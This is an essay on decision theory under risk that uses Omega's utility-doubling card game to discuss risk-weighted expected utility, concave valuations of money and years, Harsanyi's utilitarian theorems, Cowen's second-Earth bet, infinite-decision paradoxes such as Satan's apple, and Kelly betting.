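Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the preferences irrational, or describing the choices differently. One could call the preferences irrational because tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever lottery one picks from a pair, so it seems that only the other eleven should count. Leonard Savage built his theory on a similar rule, the sure-thing principle, but he acknowledged that introspection about such cases seems to be evidence against it.

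The third response counts the $0 in the first risky lottery as "$0 and regret", since the loser gave up a certain million. A card player could similarly say that dying from a card they chose to draw is worse than simply dying. This removes the conflict with expected utility, but critics worry that it also makes the theory trivial. If any unease about risk can be included in the description of an outcome, almost any pattern of choice will count as maximising.

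### Refusing a real doubling

Lara Buchak takes the first option and rejects expected utility theory. Her alternative uses utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. Two people might both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss for two cups or none, one because she cannot tolerate a second cup, and the other because he wants to be sure of getting some coffee, though he would enjoy the second cup as much as the first. Expected utility theory has to represent both as getting less utility from the second cup than from the first. Buchak can give the second person equal utilities for the two cups and a cautious attitude to risk.

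Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), changes the formula that builds up expected utility in steps from the worst outcome. In the card game it becomes

REU = U(death) + R(P(at least present life)) × [U(present life) − U(death)] + R(P(prize)) × [U(prize) − U(present life)]

The player's risk function, R, turns each probability into a weight and rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious player's function gives improvements less weight the less likely they are.

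In a constructed example, R(p) = p³, and death, the present life and the prize have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Refusing to draw scores 1, and drawing scores R(chance of at least the present life) + R(chance of the prize). In the simpler deck both chances are 0.9, so the draw scores 0.9³ + 0.9³ = 1.458 and the player accepts. In Goetz's deck the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, so the draw scores 0.9³ + 0.5³ = 0.854 and the player refuses, although a maximiser would value the same draw at 1.4.

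Weighting each outcome separately gives the same result. An outcome's weight is R applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus R applied to the chance of doing better.

| Card in Goetz's deck | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles utility | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.604 |
| Kills | 0 | 0.1 | 0.271 |

Easwaran (2026) shows in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that changing the zero or the unit of utility does not alter how the rule ranks gambles. Doubling utility, measured from death, is therefore as well defined here as it is for a maximiser. The utilities also come from preferences, since a theorem of Buchak's derives them, together with the probabilities and the risk function, from preferences that satisfy weaker axioms than independence. Conchis considered only VNM utility and quantities such as happiness. A player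 who follows this rule has a third kind of utility, and can still decline a gamble in which Omega would double it.

Cubing the probabilities is very cautious, though. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can either see 49 for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the 49 seems reasonable, and R(p) = p^k allows it for any k above about 1.03. He calls a k of about 1.5 moderately risk-averse, since at that value she would give up the gamble to see about 35 species for certain. With k = 3 she would give it up for 13. A player with k = 1.5 values a draw from Goetz's deck at about 1.21 and accepts. A player refuses that deck only if k is above about 2.25, and refuses the simpler deck only if k is above about 6.6.

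The main argument for the rule is that someone choosing good means to their ends must count every improvement in a possible outcome in a gamble's favour, but need not weight it in strict proportion to its probability. Expected utility theory also has trouble explaining ordinary caution about money. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that a maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

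The card game gives an argument on the other side. Without the blank cards, Goetz's deck has five stars for every skull. The player who cubes probabilities values a draw from this deck at 2 × (5/6)³ = 1.16 and accepts it, even though the chance of death has risen from 10 per cent to about 17. The same player refuses the deck with blanks. Drawing a blank leaves the player exactly where refusing would, so independence requires the same answer for both decks. A defender of the rule can say that the blanks matter because they reduce the chance of a star from five in six to one in two, and that the player is judging the gamble as a whole.

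That defence is harder to maintain if the player gets information partway through. Suppose Omega draws a card face down and announces whether it is blank before the player decides. If it is blank, the player loses nothing by taking it. If it isn't, the player wants it. So the player is willing to take the card after either announcement, but refuses it if they have to decide before hearing one. Inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed objection to theories that give up independence. Rachael Briggs also argues that people who follow the rule lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak replies that her critics have not shown the rule to be irrational, but accepts that they have identified some of its drawbacks. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, conclude that no existing theory of how people should choose handles risk adequately.

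Risk aversion does not always favour survival. Pettigrew applies the rule to a choice between a charity that works to prevent human extinction, one that works towards a painless end for humanity, and doing nothing. In his model, preventing extinction has the highest expected utility. With k above 1.5, the rule instead ranks the charity working towards a painless end highest, because the worst possibility is a billion years of misery, and extinction makes that less likely. In the card game, death is the worst outcome, so the same caution makes the player more reluctant to draw.

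## Doubling something the agent values instead of its utility

A player can also be cautious without breaking any axiom of expected utility theory if Omega doubles something other than VNM utility, such as the player's money, years of life or happiness. Each of these is a valued quantity, something the agent cares about and can measure without consulting its preferences among gambles. Conchis had argued that an offer to double VNM utility settles the player's choice in advance, and thought we could learn something from the game only if Omega doubled a valued quantity instead. Conchis worked out three cases for the simpler deck.

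### Two functions

Conchis describes the player with two functions. The first, V, gives each possible history of the world a number for how much of the valued quantity it contains. The second, f, turns that number into the utility whose expectation the player maximises:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × f(V(o))

A quantity V such as years of life has a natural zero, so doubling it has a definite meaning. If the player's utility is a function f of V, the shape of f represents the player's attitude to risk. If f is a straight line, the player cares only about the average V of a gamble. If f is concave, each further unit of V adds less utility than the one before, and the player prefers 50 years for certain to an even chance of 100 years or none. If f is convex, each further unit adds more utility, and the player prefers the gamble.

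The player is still an ordinary maximiser, whatever the shape of f. It weights every outcome by its probability, unlike Buchak's cautious player, and is cautious only because large amounts of V add little utility.

In conchis's three cases death has V = 0, and ln is the natural logarithm, a concave function.

| f | V at the start | Utility of refusing the first card | Expected utility of drawing it | What the player does |
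|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Any amount q above 0 | q | 1.8q | Draws every time |
| ln(V + 1) | 1000 | 6.91 | 6.84 | Never draws |
| ln(V + 1) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.99 | Draws nine cards, then stops |

The first player behaves exactly like the one in Goetz's argument. The second turns down a gamble with an average V of 1,800 and keeps 1,000, because this player values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 935.

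The third player accepts the same deck nine times and then refuses it. After eight stars, V is 256. Refusing the ninth card is worth ln 257 = 5.55 and drawing it is worth 0.9 × ln 513 = 5.62, so the player draws. After nine stars, V is 512. Refusing is now worth 6.2403 and drawing 6.2392, so the player stops. Once V is large, each star adds roughly 0.69 to the player's utility, but a skull takes all of it away, so the potential loss grows while the potential gain stays about the same. With this f, a player refuses the simpler deck whenever V is above about 506, which is why the player who starts at 1,000 never draws.

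Choosing a stopping point in advance gives the same answer. The expected utility of planning to draw n cards is 0.9ⁿ × ln(2ⁿ + 1), which is 2.389 for eight cards, 2.418 for nine and 2.417 for ten. The third player is therefore a counterexample to the fourth premise of the argument for playing on, that the reasoning for one draw supports every later draw. This player is still not especially prudent, since it has only a 39 per cent chance of surviving nine draws.

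The formula ln(V + 1) depends on the unit of V. Suppose the player has 40 years left to live. With V in years, drawing is worth 3.96 and refusing 3.71, so the player draws. With V in days, drawing is worth 9.25 and refusing 9.59, so the player refuses. The choice of unit shouldn't change anyone's willingness to gamble, so to describe the same player in days, we have to rewrite f as ln(V/365 + 1). The "1" in the original formula represents one year, and it sets the amount of life at which the player's caution begins to matter.

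Omega must also say over what period it will double V. One reader called the game a sucker's bet because it risked his whole future to double what he had now. He was right about that version of the game. Suppose f is a straight line and the player expects 40 equally happy years, so not drawing is worth 40. If a star doubles the happiness of the coming year only, the total rises to 41, and drawing is worth 0.9 × 41 = 36.9. If it doubles the happiness of all 40 years, drawing is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.

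Another reader objected that an Omega who doubles V is offering the wrong thing, since the player maximises f. Conchis replied that V is by definition something the player values. The two positions are compatible, because a person can want more years of life for their own sake and still not want to risk the years they have. Omega could tempt such a person only with prizes that grow much faster than doubling.

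### Happiness and value

The LessWrong user Psychohistorian introduced the simpler deck in an essay that was mainly about the difference between what people experience and what they value. Psychohistorian called units of happiness "hedons" and units of value "utilons". News of a factory fire that killed 1,000 workers does not feel ten times as bad as news of one that killed 100, but most people would judge the larger fire to be about ten times worse.

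Psychohistorian tested the distinction with another offer. A representative of Omega offers to double your happiness, but five strangers in rural China will die. He will then wipe your memory of the deal. Psychohistorian would refuse, whether the deal killed five people, 500 or 500,000. Guilt can't explain the refusal, because the memory wipe would remove it. A few moments of horror before the wipe could hardly outweigh doubled happiness for the rest of one's life.

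Caution can't explain a refusal either, because the deal involves no risk. If f depends only on the player's own happiness and rises with it, the player accepts, however concave f is. So anyone who refuses must care about something besides their own happiness. That gives them a separate reason to be wary of the card game when Omega doubles only happiness. Drawing a skull may also deprive them of things that drawing a star doesn't increase, such as the chance to look after their children.

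Robert Nozick's experience machine also removes the victims. Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, describes a version in which the machine's owner knows what life you will lead and offers you an illusory one that goes slightly better. Friedman points out that you would obviously accept if choice were entirely about happiness, happiness were a state of mind, and the economist's utility were the same as the philosopher's. Anyone who hesitates has to give up at least one of these assumptions.

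One commenter doubted that people maximise value either. He cited estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that a donation of between $200 and $1,000 could save a life in Africa. Most people who could afford to give that much spend it on better cars or family holidays, which don't come close to doubling their happiness. Even if killing strangers is worse than failing to save them, there is still a large gap between what people say they value and what they buy.

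Conchis suggested that we can rank histories of the world by how they would make us feel, by how good we think they would be for us, by how good we think they would be impartially, or by which we would actually choose. A person who refuses Omega's deal and then buys the car may be using the impartial ranking for one decision and the ranking by actual choice for the other. Only the ranking by actual choice, if it extends consistently to gambles, has to yield a VNM utility function.

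### Risk and goodness

Caution about years or happiness is easy to defend, because a second equal amount of either may do a person less good than the first. It is harder to defend if V already includes everything that makes a life good for the person living it. A player with f = ln(V + 1) then agrees that a life at 2,000 is twice as good as a life at 1,000, but acts as if it were only 10 per cent better.

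What Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected good for them is at least as great. If the hypothesis is true and V measures goodness, f has to be a straight line, and a player who cares only about their own good should draw from the simpler deck every time. The VNM axioms do not imply the hypothesis, because a player with any increasing f satisfies all four. Allais held that rationality allows any attitude to risk here.

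The fullest dispute about this question grew out of an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Harsanyi offered two theorems in support of this view in the 1950s, and Greaves sets out both in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The Aggregation Theorem concerns a fixed population. It assumes one ranking of gambles by how good they are overall and one for each person by how good they are for that person, all satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if a gamble is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Then, with a suitable choice of each person's VNM scale, the overall value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's VNM utilities. The Impartial Observer Theorem derives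 a similar sum from what a person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of VNM utilities need not be a sum of well-being. The theorems guarantee that the two measures rank a person's possible lives in the same order, but not that the gaps between those lives have the same proportions. In a constructed example, two people each have VNM utility f = ln(V + 1), where V is well-being, and their VNM utilities are counted in the same unit.

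| Policy | Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Sum of VNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1000 and 10 | 1010 | 9.31 |
| Equal | 400 and 400 | 800 | 11.99 |

A utilitarian who adds up well-being chooses the unequal policy, while Harsanyi's sum favours the equal one. If V is the right measure of well-being, Harsanyi has defended something closer to prioritarianism, which adds up a concave function of well-being and so gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. The example also assumes that different people's utilities share a common unit, although each person's VNM scale comes from a separate ranking. Greaves accepts that without a way to compare people's units, Harsanyi has shown at most that overall good is a weighted sum.

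Harsanyi didn't see what Sen was asking for. He thought Sen would let society maximise a sum of VNM utilities but forbid anyone to call them welfare, and he described this as a "camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not VNM numbers, and the other answers that they come from introspection.

Greaves considers whether Harsanyi and Sen had different standards for a meaningful concept. Harsanyi may have thought that a concept needs a procedure for measuring it, which choices among gambles provide, while Sen was content to rely on intuition. She finds neither standard tenable. She suggests that words such as "well-being", as utilitarians used them before decision theory, were indeterminate between several ways of turning a ranking of lives into a scale. If so, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by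 using VNM utility, and Sen had no independent quantity with which to prove him wrong. She calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", though her conclusion about what the word meant is tentative.

If Greaves is right, two descriptions of the cautious card player may be equally good. We can say that the player is averse to risk in well-being, or that the doubled life is less than twice as good for them as their present life. On the second description, Bernoulli's hypothesis is true because of how we chose to measure goodness, so it can't give the player a reason to draw. This indeterminacy doesn't extend to quantities that have their own measure, such as years of life. Forty years is half of eighty whatever anyone means by "well-being", so a player who won't risk forty years for a chance of eighty is cautious about years.

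Goetz's argument for average utilitarianism depends on the same distinction. One of his examples is a choice between a guaranteed future with a value, u, of 10 and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a future worth 101 and otherwise nothing. A maximiser of expected u must take the gamble, because its expected u is 10.1.

Readers replied that someone who dislikes this result can maximise the expected logarithm of u. Goetz answered that such a person no longer maximises expected u. Both were right. If 101 and 10 are amounts of V, a player with f = ln(V + 1) values the gamble at 0.46 and the certain 10 at 2.40, so the player chooses the certain 10 without breaking any axiom. If they are instead VNM utilities, they already reflect the player's caution, and the player prefers the gamble.

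Neither reading justifies Goetz's step from a single agent to a society. Harsanyi based that step on a premise linking what is good for each person to what is good overall, whereas Goetz relied on the resemblance between averaging over futures and averaging over people. In a fixed population, average and total utility rank outcomes in the same order, so Harsanyi's theorem would support Goetz's conclusion to the extent that it supports utilitarianism.

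### Diminishing returns counted twice

Some of the reluctance to play may come from valuing each further unit of utility less, a habit that serves people well with money. *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001) reports two studies in which participants judged how desirable various distributions of life expectancy or money were. They responded less to differences at the high end of each scale, as one would expect if further years and dollars do less good. They also rated the utility of what individuals received. When Greene and Baron described the distributions by utility ratings instead of years or dollars, the participants' sensitivity to differences declined at the high end to an equivalent degree, even though the ratings already allowed for diminishing returns. In one experiment the participants judged gambles, and were averse to risk in utility as well as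 in money.

Suppose someone rates nothing at 0, $100 at 10 and $400 at 20. An even chance of $400 or nothing has an average rating of 10, so on these ratings it is as good as $100 for certain, even though it pays $200 on average. If we hide the sums and offer a choice between a certain 10 and an even chance of 20 or 0, many people will still feel that the certain 10 is better. But the rating for $400 is already only twice as high for four times the money, so preferring the certain 10 discounts the larger sum a second time.

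Greene and Baron think that people apply a reasonable rule of thumb too widely, and that the same mistake may account for one classic objection to utilitarian distributions. A card player who hears "double your utility" and thinks of doubling a salary would also be making this mistake. The studies are good evidence that people treat utility this way, but they can't show on their own that doing so is always a mistake, because a rating of how good an outcome is may be closer to V than to VNM utility. Aversion to risk in such ratings is an error only if Bernoulli's hypothesis holds for them.

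### A second Earth

The card game has a counterpart in which the stake is the whole world. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether a follower of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried says he feels strongly that they should. Cowen describes a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried is willing to play, even after Cowen suggests that repeated play would end in nonexistence.

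Cowen's game doubles the number of Earths, which doubles utility only if the second Earth adds as much utility as the first. If the first Earth is worth 1 and the second adds x, playing has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 + x). That is more than 1 only if x is above about 0.96, so a maximiser would refuse if the second Earth added even 4 per cent less than the first. A player whose utility is f = ln(V + 1), where V is the number of Earths, would need at least a 63 per cent chance of winning.

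Whether a second Earth adds as much value as the first depends partly on how value adds up. Lengths add because we can lay two rods end to end. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) looks for a similar way to combine the things that have well-being. Candidates include joining parts of one life, and placing whole lives one after another or side by side. Cowen's game places whole populations side by side, and Bankman-Fried's answer assumes that their combined value is the sum of their separate values.

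Bankman-Fried noted that if the second Earth were in our own universe, duplicating the Earth might not double the value, because people might eventually have colonised the other planet without the game. Suppose that without the game, settlers would have a chance q of making the empty planet as valuable as Earth. Refusing is then worth 1 + q and playing is worth 1.02, so refusing is better if q is above 2 per cent. Bankman-Fried avoided this problem by assuming that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact.

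Bankman-Fried gave a similar but more guarded answer about philanthropy on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the richest people will eventually all be utilitarian philanthropists, because philanthropists do not face the diminishing returns of personal consumption and are therefore neutral about risk. Bankman-Fried did not go as far as "all", but he thought the suggestion was partly right. He expected people who want to help the world to be overrepresented among the most successful and perhaps also the least. Patel's suggestion combines two claims. The first, about V, is that the good a donor does rises in proportion to the money given. The second, about f, is that the donor should be neutral about risks to the amount of good done. A donor could accept the first and still prefer to save 1,000 lives for certain rather than take a 51 per cent chance of saving 2,000.

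After FTX collapsed, critics cited Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen as a warning they should have noticed. One defender thought he was right about the bet and that his real failing was recklessness about the consequences of his actions. The defender argued that people who recoil from the bet imagine too small a prize. For someone who values everything that humanity might become, twice as many people would not come close to doubling the value of the world. A prize that did might be a world in which nobody aged and people were almost immune to suffering. This is a reasonable defence of staking the world on a true doubling of its value, but it also implies that Bankman-Fried should have refused the game Cowen described.

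Others would refuse the gamble even for the better prize. One commenter was not confident enough in maximising expected value to stake the universe on it, but admitted having no better rule. Another found Bankman-Fried's answer too tolerant of risk but could not find an alternative without strange implications. Some defenders of utilitarianism dismiss such cases because they think nobody has reliable intuitions about enormous numbers and tiny probabilities. That objection is somewhat persuasive for long series of bets, but a single round of Cowen's game involves only a doubling and nearly even odds.

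Taking the bet also means treating existing people as replaceable. If the second Earth has its own population, the people on the first gain nothing when it appears, and they face a 49 per cent chance of death. The bet is worth taking only if the lives of additional happy people count as a good that can outweigh that risk. Many people who care about the world don't value it that way, and for them a second Earth would not double V.

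## When every draw looks good and the whole series is fatal

Cowen suggested that repeated rounds of his second-Earth game would end in nonexistence, and a player who keeps drawing Omega's cards faces the same prospect. Suppose that each star in the simpler deck doubles the player's VNM utility, and that death always has a utility of 0. The player whose utility was ln(V + 1) stopped after nine draws because further stars added too little utility. The player in this case has no such reason to stop, because every star doubles its utility.

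A player who plans to draw n cards survives them all with probability 0.9ⁿ and then has a utility of 2ⁿ. The plan's expected utility is therefore 0.9ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or 1.8ⁿ.

| Draws planned | Chance of survival | Utility if alive | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 53% | 64 | 34 |
| 7 | 48% | 128 | 61 |
| 20 | 12% | 1,048,576 | 127,482 |
| 60 | 0.18% | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 2.07 × 10¹⁵ |

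After seven or more draws, a player is more likely to be dead than alive. If 10,000 players each planned 60 draws, about 18 would survive, and the group's average utility would come entirely from them. Each further draw kills about a tenth of the survivors and doubles the utility of the rest, so the average keeps rising as the number of survivors falls.

The St. Petersburg game also owes its high average to rare wins. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance halves each time the prize doubles, so each possible result adds $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite. By contrast, any fixed number of draws in the card game has a finite expected utility. The St. Petersburg player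 also always wins at least $2, while a card player who draws 59 stars and then a skull has nothing.

### No best place to stop

If Omega offers exactly 60 cards, a maximiser takes all 60. With one card left, drawing is worth 1.8 times as much as stopping. With two left, the maximiser knows that it would take the last one, so drawing is worth 1.8² times as much as stopping, and the same reasoning applies back to the first card. Taking all 60 brings a 99.82 per cent chance of death, which is a disturbing result for a theory of rational choice. But this plan has a higher expected utility than any other, so the maximiser is not confused about its own aims.

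With an unlimited deck, there is no best plan. Stopping after n + 1 draws is always 1.8 times as good as stopping after n, but a player that never stops is certain to draw a skull eventually, on average on the tenth card. If it draws too quickly to enjoy its winnings, never stopping is worth 0, less than not playing at all.

So the plans get better without limit, but the plan they approach is the worst of all. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of problem "discontinuity at infinity". It arises when a sequence of choices, each apparently reasonable, converges on a choice whose utility is far below what the utilities in the sequence were approaching.

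Leaving the stopping point to chance does not produce a best plan either. Suppose that before each card a random device ends the game with a probability of 40 per cent. The chance that the device allows exactly n cards is 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ, and a plan to draw n cards has an expected utility of 1.8ⁿ, so the overall expected utility is 0.4 × (1 + 1.08 + 1.08² + …), which is infinite. This is so even though the device allows only 1.5 cards on average and the player has an 87 per cent chance of surviving. Drawing one more card after the device ends the game would be better at every possible stopping point, but both plans have infinite expected utility, so a maximiser cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

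An agent can lack a best option even when there is no risk. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an agent who may name any whole number and receive that many dollars. If the agent values every dollar equally, each number is worse than the next. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life approaches a ceiling, they advise picking a very large number, since that comes close to the ceiling. If utility rises in proportion to length of life, they think we can only rank the choices, with each longer life better than any shorter one. Meacham prefers to let the agent settle for any option above some very high threshold.

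A high threshold is harmless when the player only has to name a number, since a billion is as easy to name as a thousand, but it is dangerous in the card game. A player who insists on an expected utility of at least a million must plan 24 draws and has an 8 per cent chance of surviving them. A player with a low threshold could stop after one card, but expected utility theory gives no reason to set the threshold low, and ranking the plans by expected utility alone puts 60 draws above 24.

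### Hell, roubles and apples

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne tell several stories in which someone accepts one good offer after another and ends up badly off. In one, Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, before he has enjoyed any of his reward, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he spends eternity in Hell.

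In another story, Trump pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for an endless series of gifts. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him numbers 11 to 20, and he burns number 2. The intervals keep halving, so infinitely many exchanges take place before 1:00. Each exchange adds nine roubles to his pile, but he burns each rouble at some point before 1:00, so at 1:00 he has none.

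Arntzenius and colleagues find the same mistake in both stories. Trump judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. If he is going to accept infinitely many of those, he will have no roubles at 1:00 whether or not he accepts the first offer. The card player can make the same mistake, because a draw is worth 1.8 times what the player already has only if the player will stop drawing at some later point.

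Their third story, Satan's apple, is harder to dismiss. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and still stays. If she takes infinitely many others, she is expelled either way but gets more apple. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

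Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that rationality then requires her to take every piece. They compare her with someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, in which one pair of green trousers goes better with everything than any other pair. At least one outfit must be as good as any other, and swapping in the green trousers would improve any outfit without them, so the best outfit includes them. This argument fails if there is no best outfit, as there may not be in an infinite wardrobe. Eve has no best set of pieces, so she can reasonably leave some of them, even though each one would make her better off.

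Their conclusion is harsher if Eve decides one piece at a time. If she can't bind herself to a plan and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, she ought to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. To make this easier to accept, they imagine an infinite team of advisers deciding for Eve, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he does best for Eve by taking piece 37. They conclude that an agent in Eve's position is perfectly rational and suffers only because she can't bind herself.

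Unlike Eve, who can safely take any finite number of pieces, the card player risks death with every draw. The argument for each draw is also a little weaker than that for each piece. One extra draw raises the player's expected utility by 80 per cent if it will eventually stop, but makes no difference if it never will, since it will die anyway.

### Commitment as a remedy

A player that can commit to stopping might ask Omega to take the deck away after ten draws. It would then have a 35 per cent chance of survival and an expected utility of about 357, which is much better than certain death.

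The commitment has to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if Eve has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she is certain to take infinitely many. Likewise, if a player who has resolved to stop has some fixed chance of giving in each time, and gets the same offer every minute for ever, they will eventually draw a skull.

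Merely planning to stop after ten stars isn't enough either. The eleventh draw is as attractive as the first was, so a maximiser that is free to change its mind will take it. Eve has the same problem if she plans to take exactly a million pieces and then has to decide about the next one.

Any stopping point therefore seems arbitrary. A player who plans to stop after ten draws has a good reason to take an eleventh and no reason not to. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and should go to one of them rather than starve. Unlike the ass, however, the card player always gives something up by choosing arbitrarily.

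How much a maximiser gives up by stopping also matters. In Meacham's version of Satan's apple, the pieces have utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion lowers Eve's utility by 10. If she stops after ten pieces, her utility is within a thousandth of 1, the limit she can approach but never reach. A card player who stops after ten draws gives up an 80 per cent improvement in expected utility, and one who stops after a thousand gives up the same percentage. The player's loss from stopping would shrink as Eve's does only if the player's utility had an upper limit.

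Committing to a number of draws doesn't make a maximiser cautious either. It would rather commit to 60 draws than to ten, and to 600 than to 60. A player who chooses ten because it refuses to accept a greater risk of death has a sensible reason, but that reason doesn't come from expected utility theory.

Meacham doubts that an agent's inability to bind herself excuses standard decision theory. He attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues a "Binding Principle", on which a theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Eve's success in that problem would not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one.

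The principle is less plausible because Meacham constructs a rule that can keep Eve in the Garden without binding. His "cohesive" decision theory evaluates complete strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and utilities, and the agent should follow the best one. She should therefore act as she would have bound herself to act if she could, and Eve may stop after finitely many pieces.

This helps the card player less. The best initial strategy with 60 cards is to draw them all. No strategy is best if the deck is unlimited, so Meacham has to fall back on his threshold. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed rules that can require an agent to carry out a plan it has made. Such rules give the player a reason to stop where it planned to, but they don't help it decide where that should be.

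### Whether ruin shows a mistake

Drawing for ever leads to certain death, but that doesn't show that each draw is a mistake. A single draw is a good gamble for a player who then leaves, and because the terms never change, no later draw stands out as the mistake.

Another response could be that the whole pattern of choices is irrational although each choice is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this because people make decisions one at a time, and a rule about patterns would not give anyone a motive to decide differently. But excusing Eve creates a problem for money pump arguments. Bartha and colleagues note that agents in such stories are open to a kind of money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid, which would undermine the usual defence of transitivity. A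 maximiser who accepts predictable ruin in the card game therefore can't easily criticise people with intransitive preferences on the grounds that they face predictable ruin.

A player that foresees its own choices also faces a problem of consistency, because no complete pattern of choices makes each one right in light of the others. Suppose that leaving the table ends the game for good. If the player is going to leave at some later point, it does better to draw now. If it would never leave later, it should leave now, because drawing would lead to certain death. Suppose it leaves after ten stars. That is right only if it would never have left after drawing again. But then it should have left after eleven stars, for the same reason. If it never leaves at all, it should have left at the start. This inconsistency is a more serious objection to the maximiser's reasoning than the prospect of death,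 though it applies only to the unlimited deck. With 60 cards, the player can reason backwards from the last one without contradiction.

With 60 cards, death is very likely but not certain. Joe Carlsmith defends gambles of this kind in *On expected utility, part 2*. He prefers a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives to saving one life for sure, even though the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

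One of his arguments builds small chances out of larger ones. Suppose you prefer an even chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and an even chance of saving 15 to saving five for certain. Then you should prefer a one in four chance of saving 15 to saving one for certain. Otherwise you would plan to turn down the second coin toss, then want it after winning the first. Even if each toss only doubles the lives at stake, so that you break even on average, a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128 after seven tosses is as good as saving one for certain. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that. The card game is also a chain of gambles, with much better odds at each step.

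Carlsmith's other arguments do not fit the card game as well. In one, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It makes no difference which equally likely ball saves a person, so we can reassign the people until each ball saves ten. The gamble is then as good as saving ten people for certain. In another, all 1,000 are drowning. The gamble gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of living, while saving one at random gives each a 0.1 per cent chance, so they would all want us to gamble. Both arguments spread the benefit over many people, but the card player has only one life, and rearranging the prizes would not let it survive drawing a skull.

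His basic defence is that a prize can be valuable enough to justify a predictable loss. That may justify 60 draws if the prize is worth 2⁶⁰, but not drawing for ever, because a player who never stops has no chance of keeping any prize. Carlsmith also calls it a red flag that, with unbounded utility, his argument from coin tosses leads to preferring a tiny chance of some enormous prize to any certain good, however great.

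### Long-run growth

Gamblers have a similar problem with money. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes John Kelly's 1956 observation that a gambler who maximises expected wealth over any fixed number of favourable bets will stake everything each time and risk total ruin. Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth instead, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth at each bet. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives the best fraction to stake as 2p − 1, which is 0.8 at the simpler deck's odds.

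The growth rate for a stake of a fraction f is

g(f) = 0.9 ln(1 + f) + 0.1 ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest at f = 0.8, where wealth grows by about 44 per cent per bet in the long run. As f approaches 1, ln(1 − f) falls without limit, and so does the growth rate. In the constructed example below, two gamblers each start with $1 and make 60 such bets.

| Stake at each bet | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of losing everything |
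|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $2.1 × 10¹⁵ | $0 | 99.82% |
| 80 per cent | $7.8 × 10¹² | $3.9 × 10⁹ | 0% |

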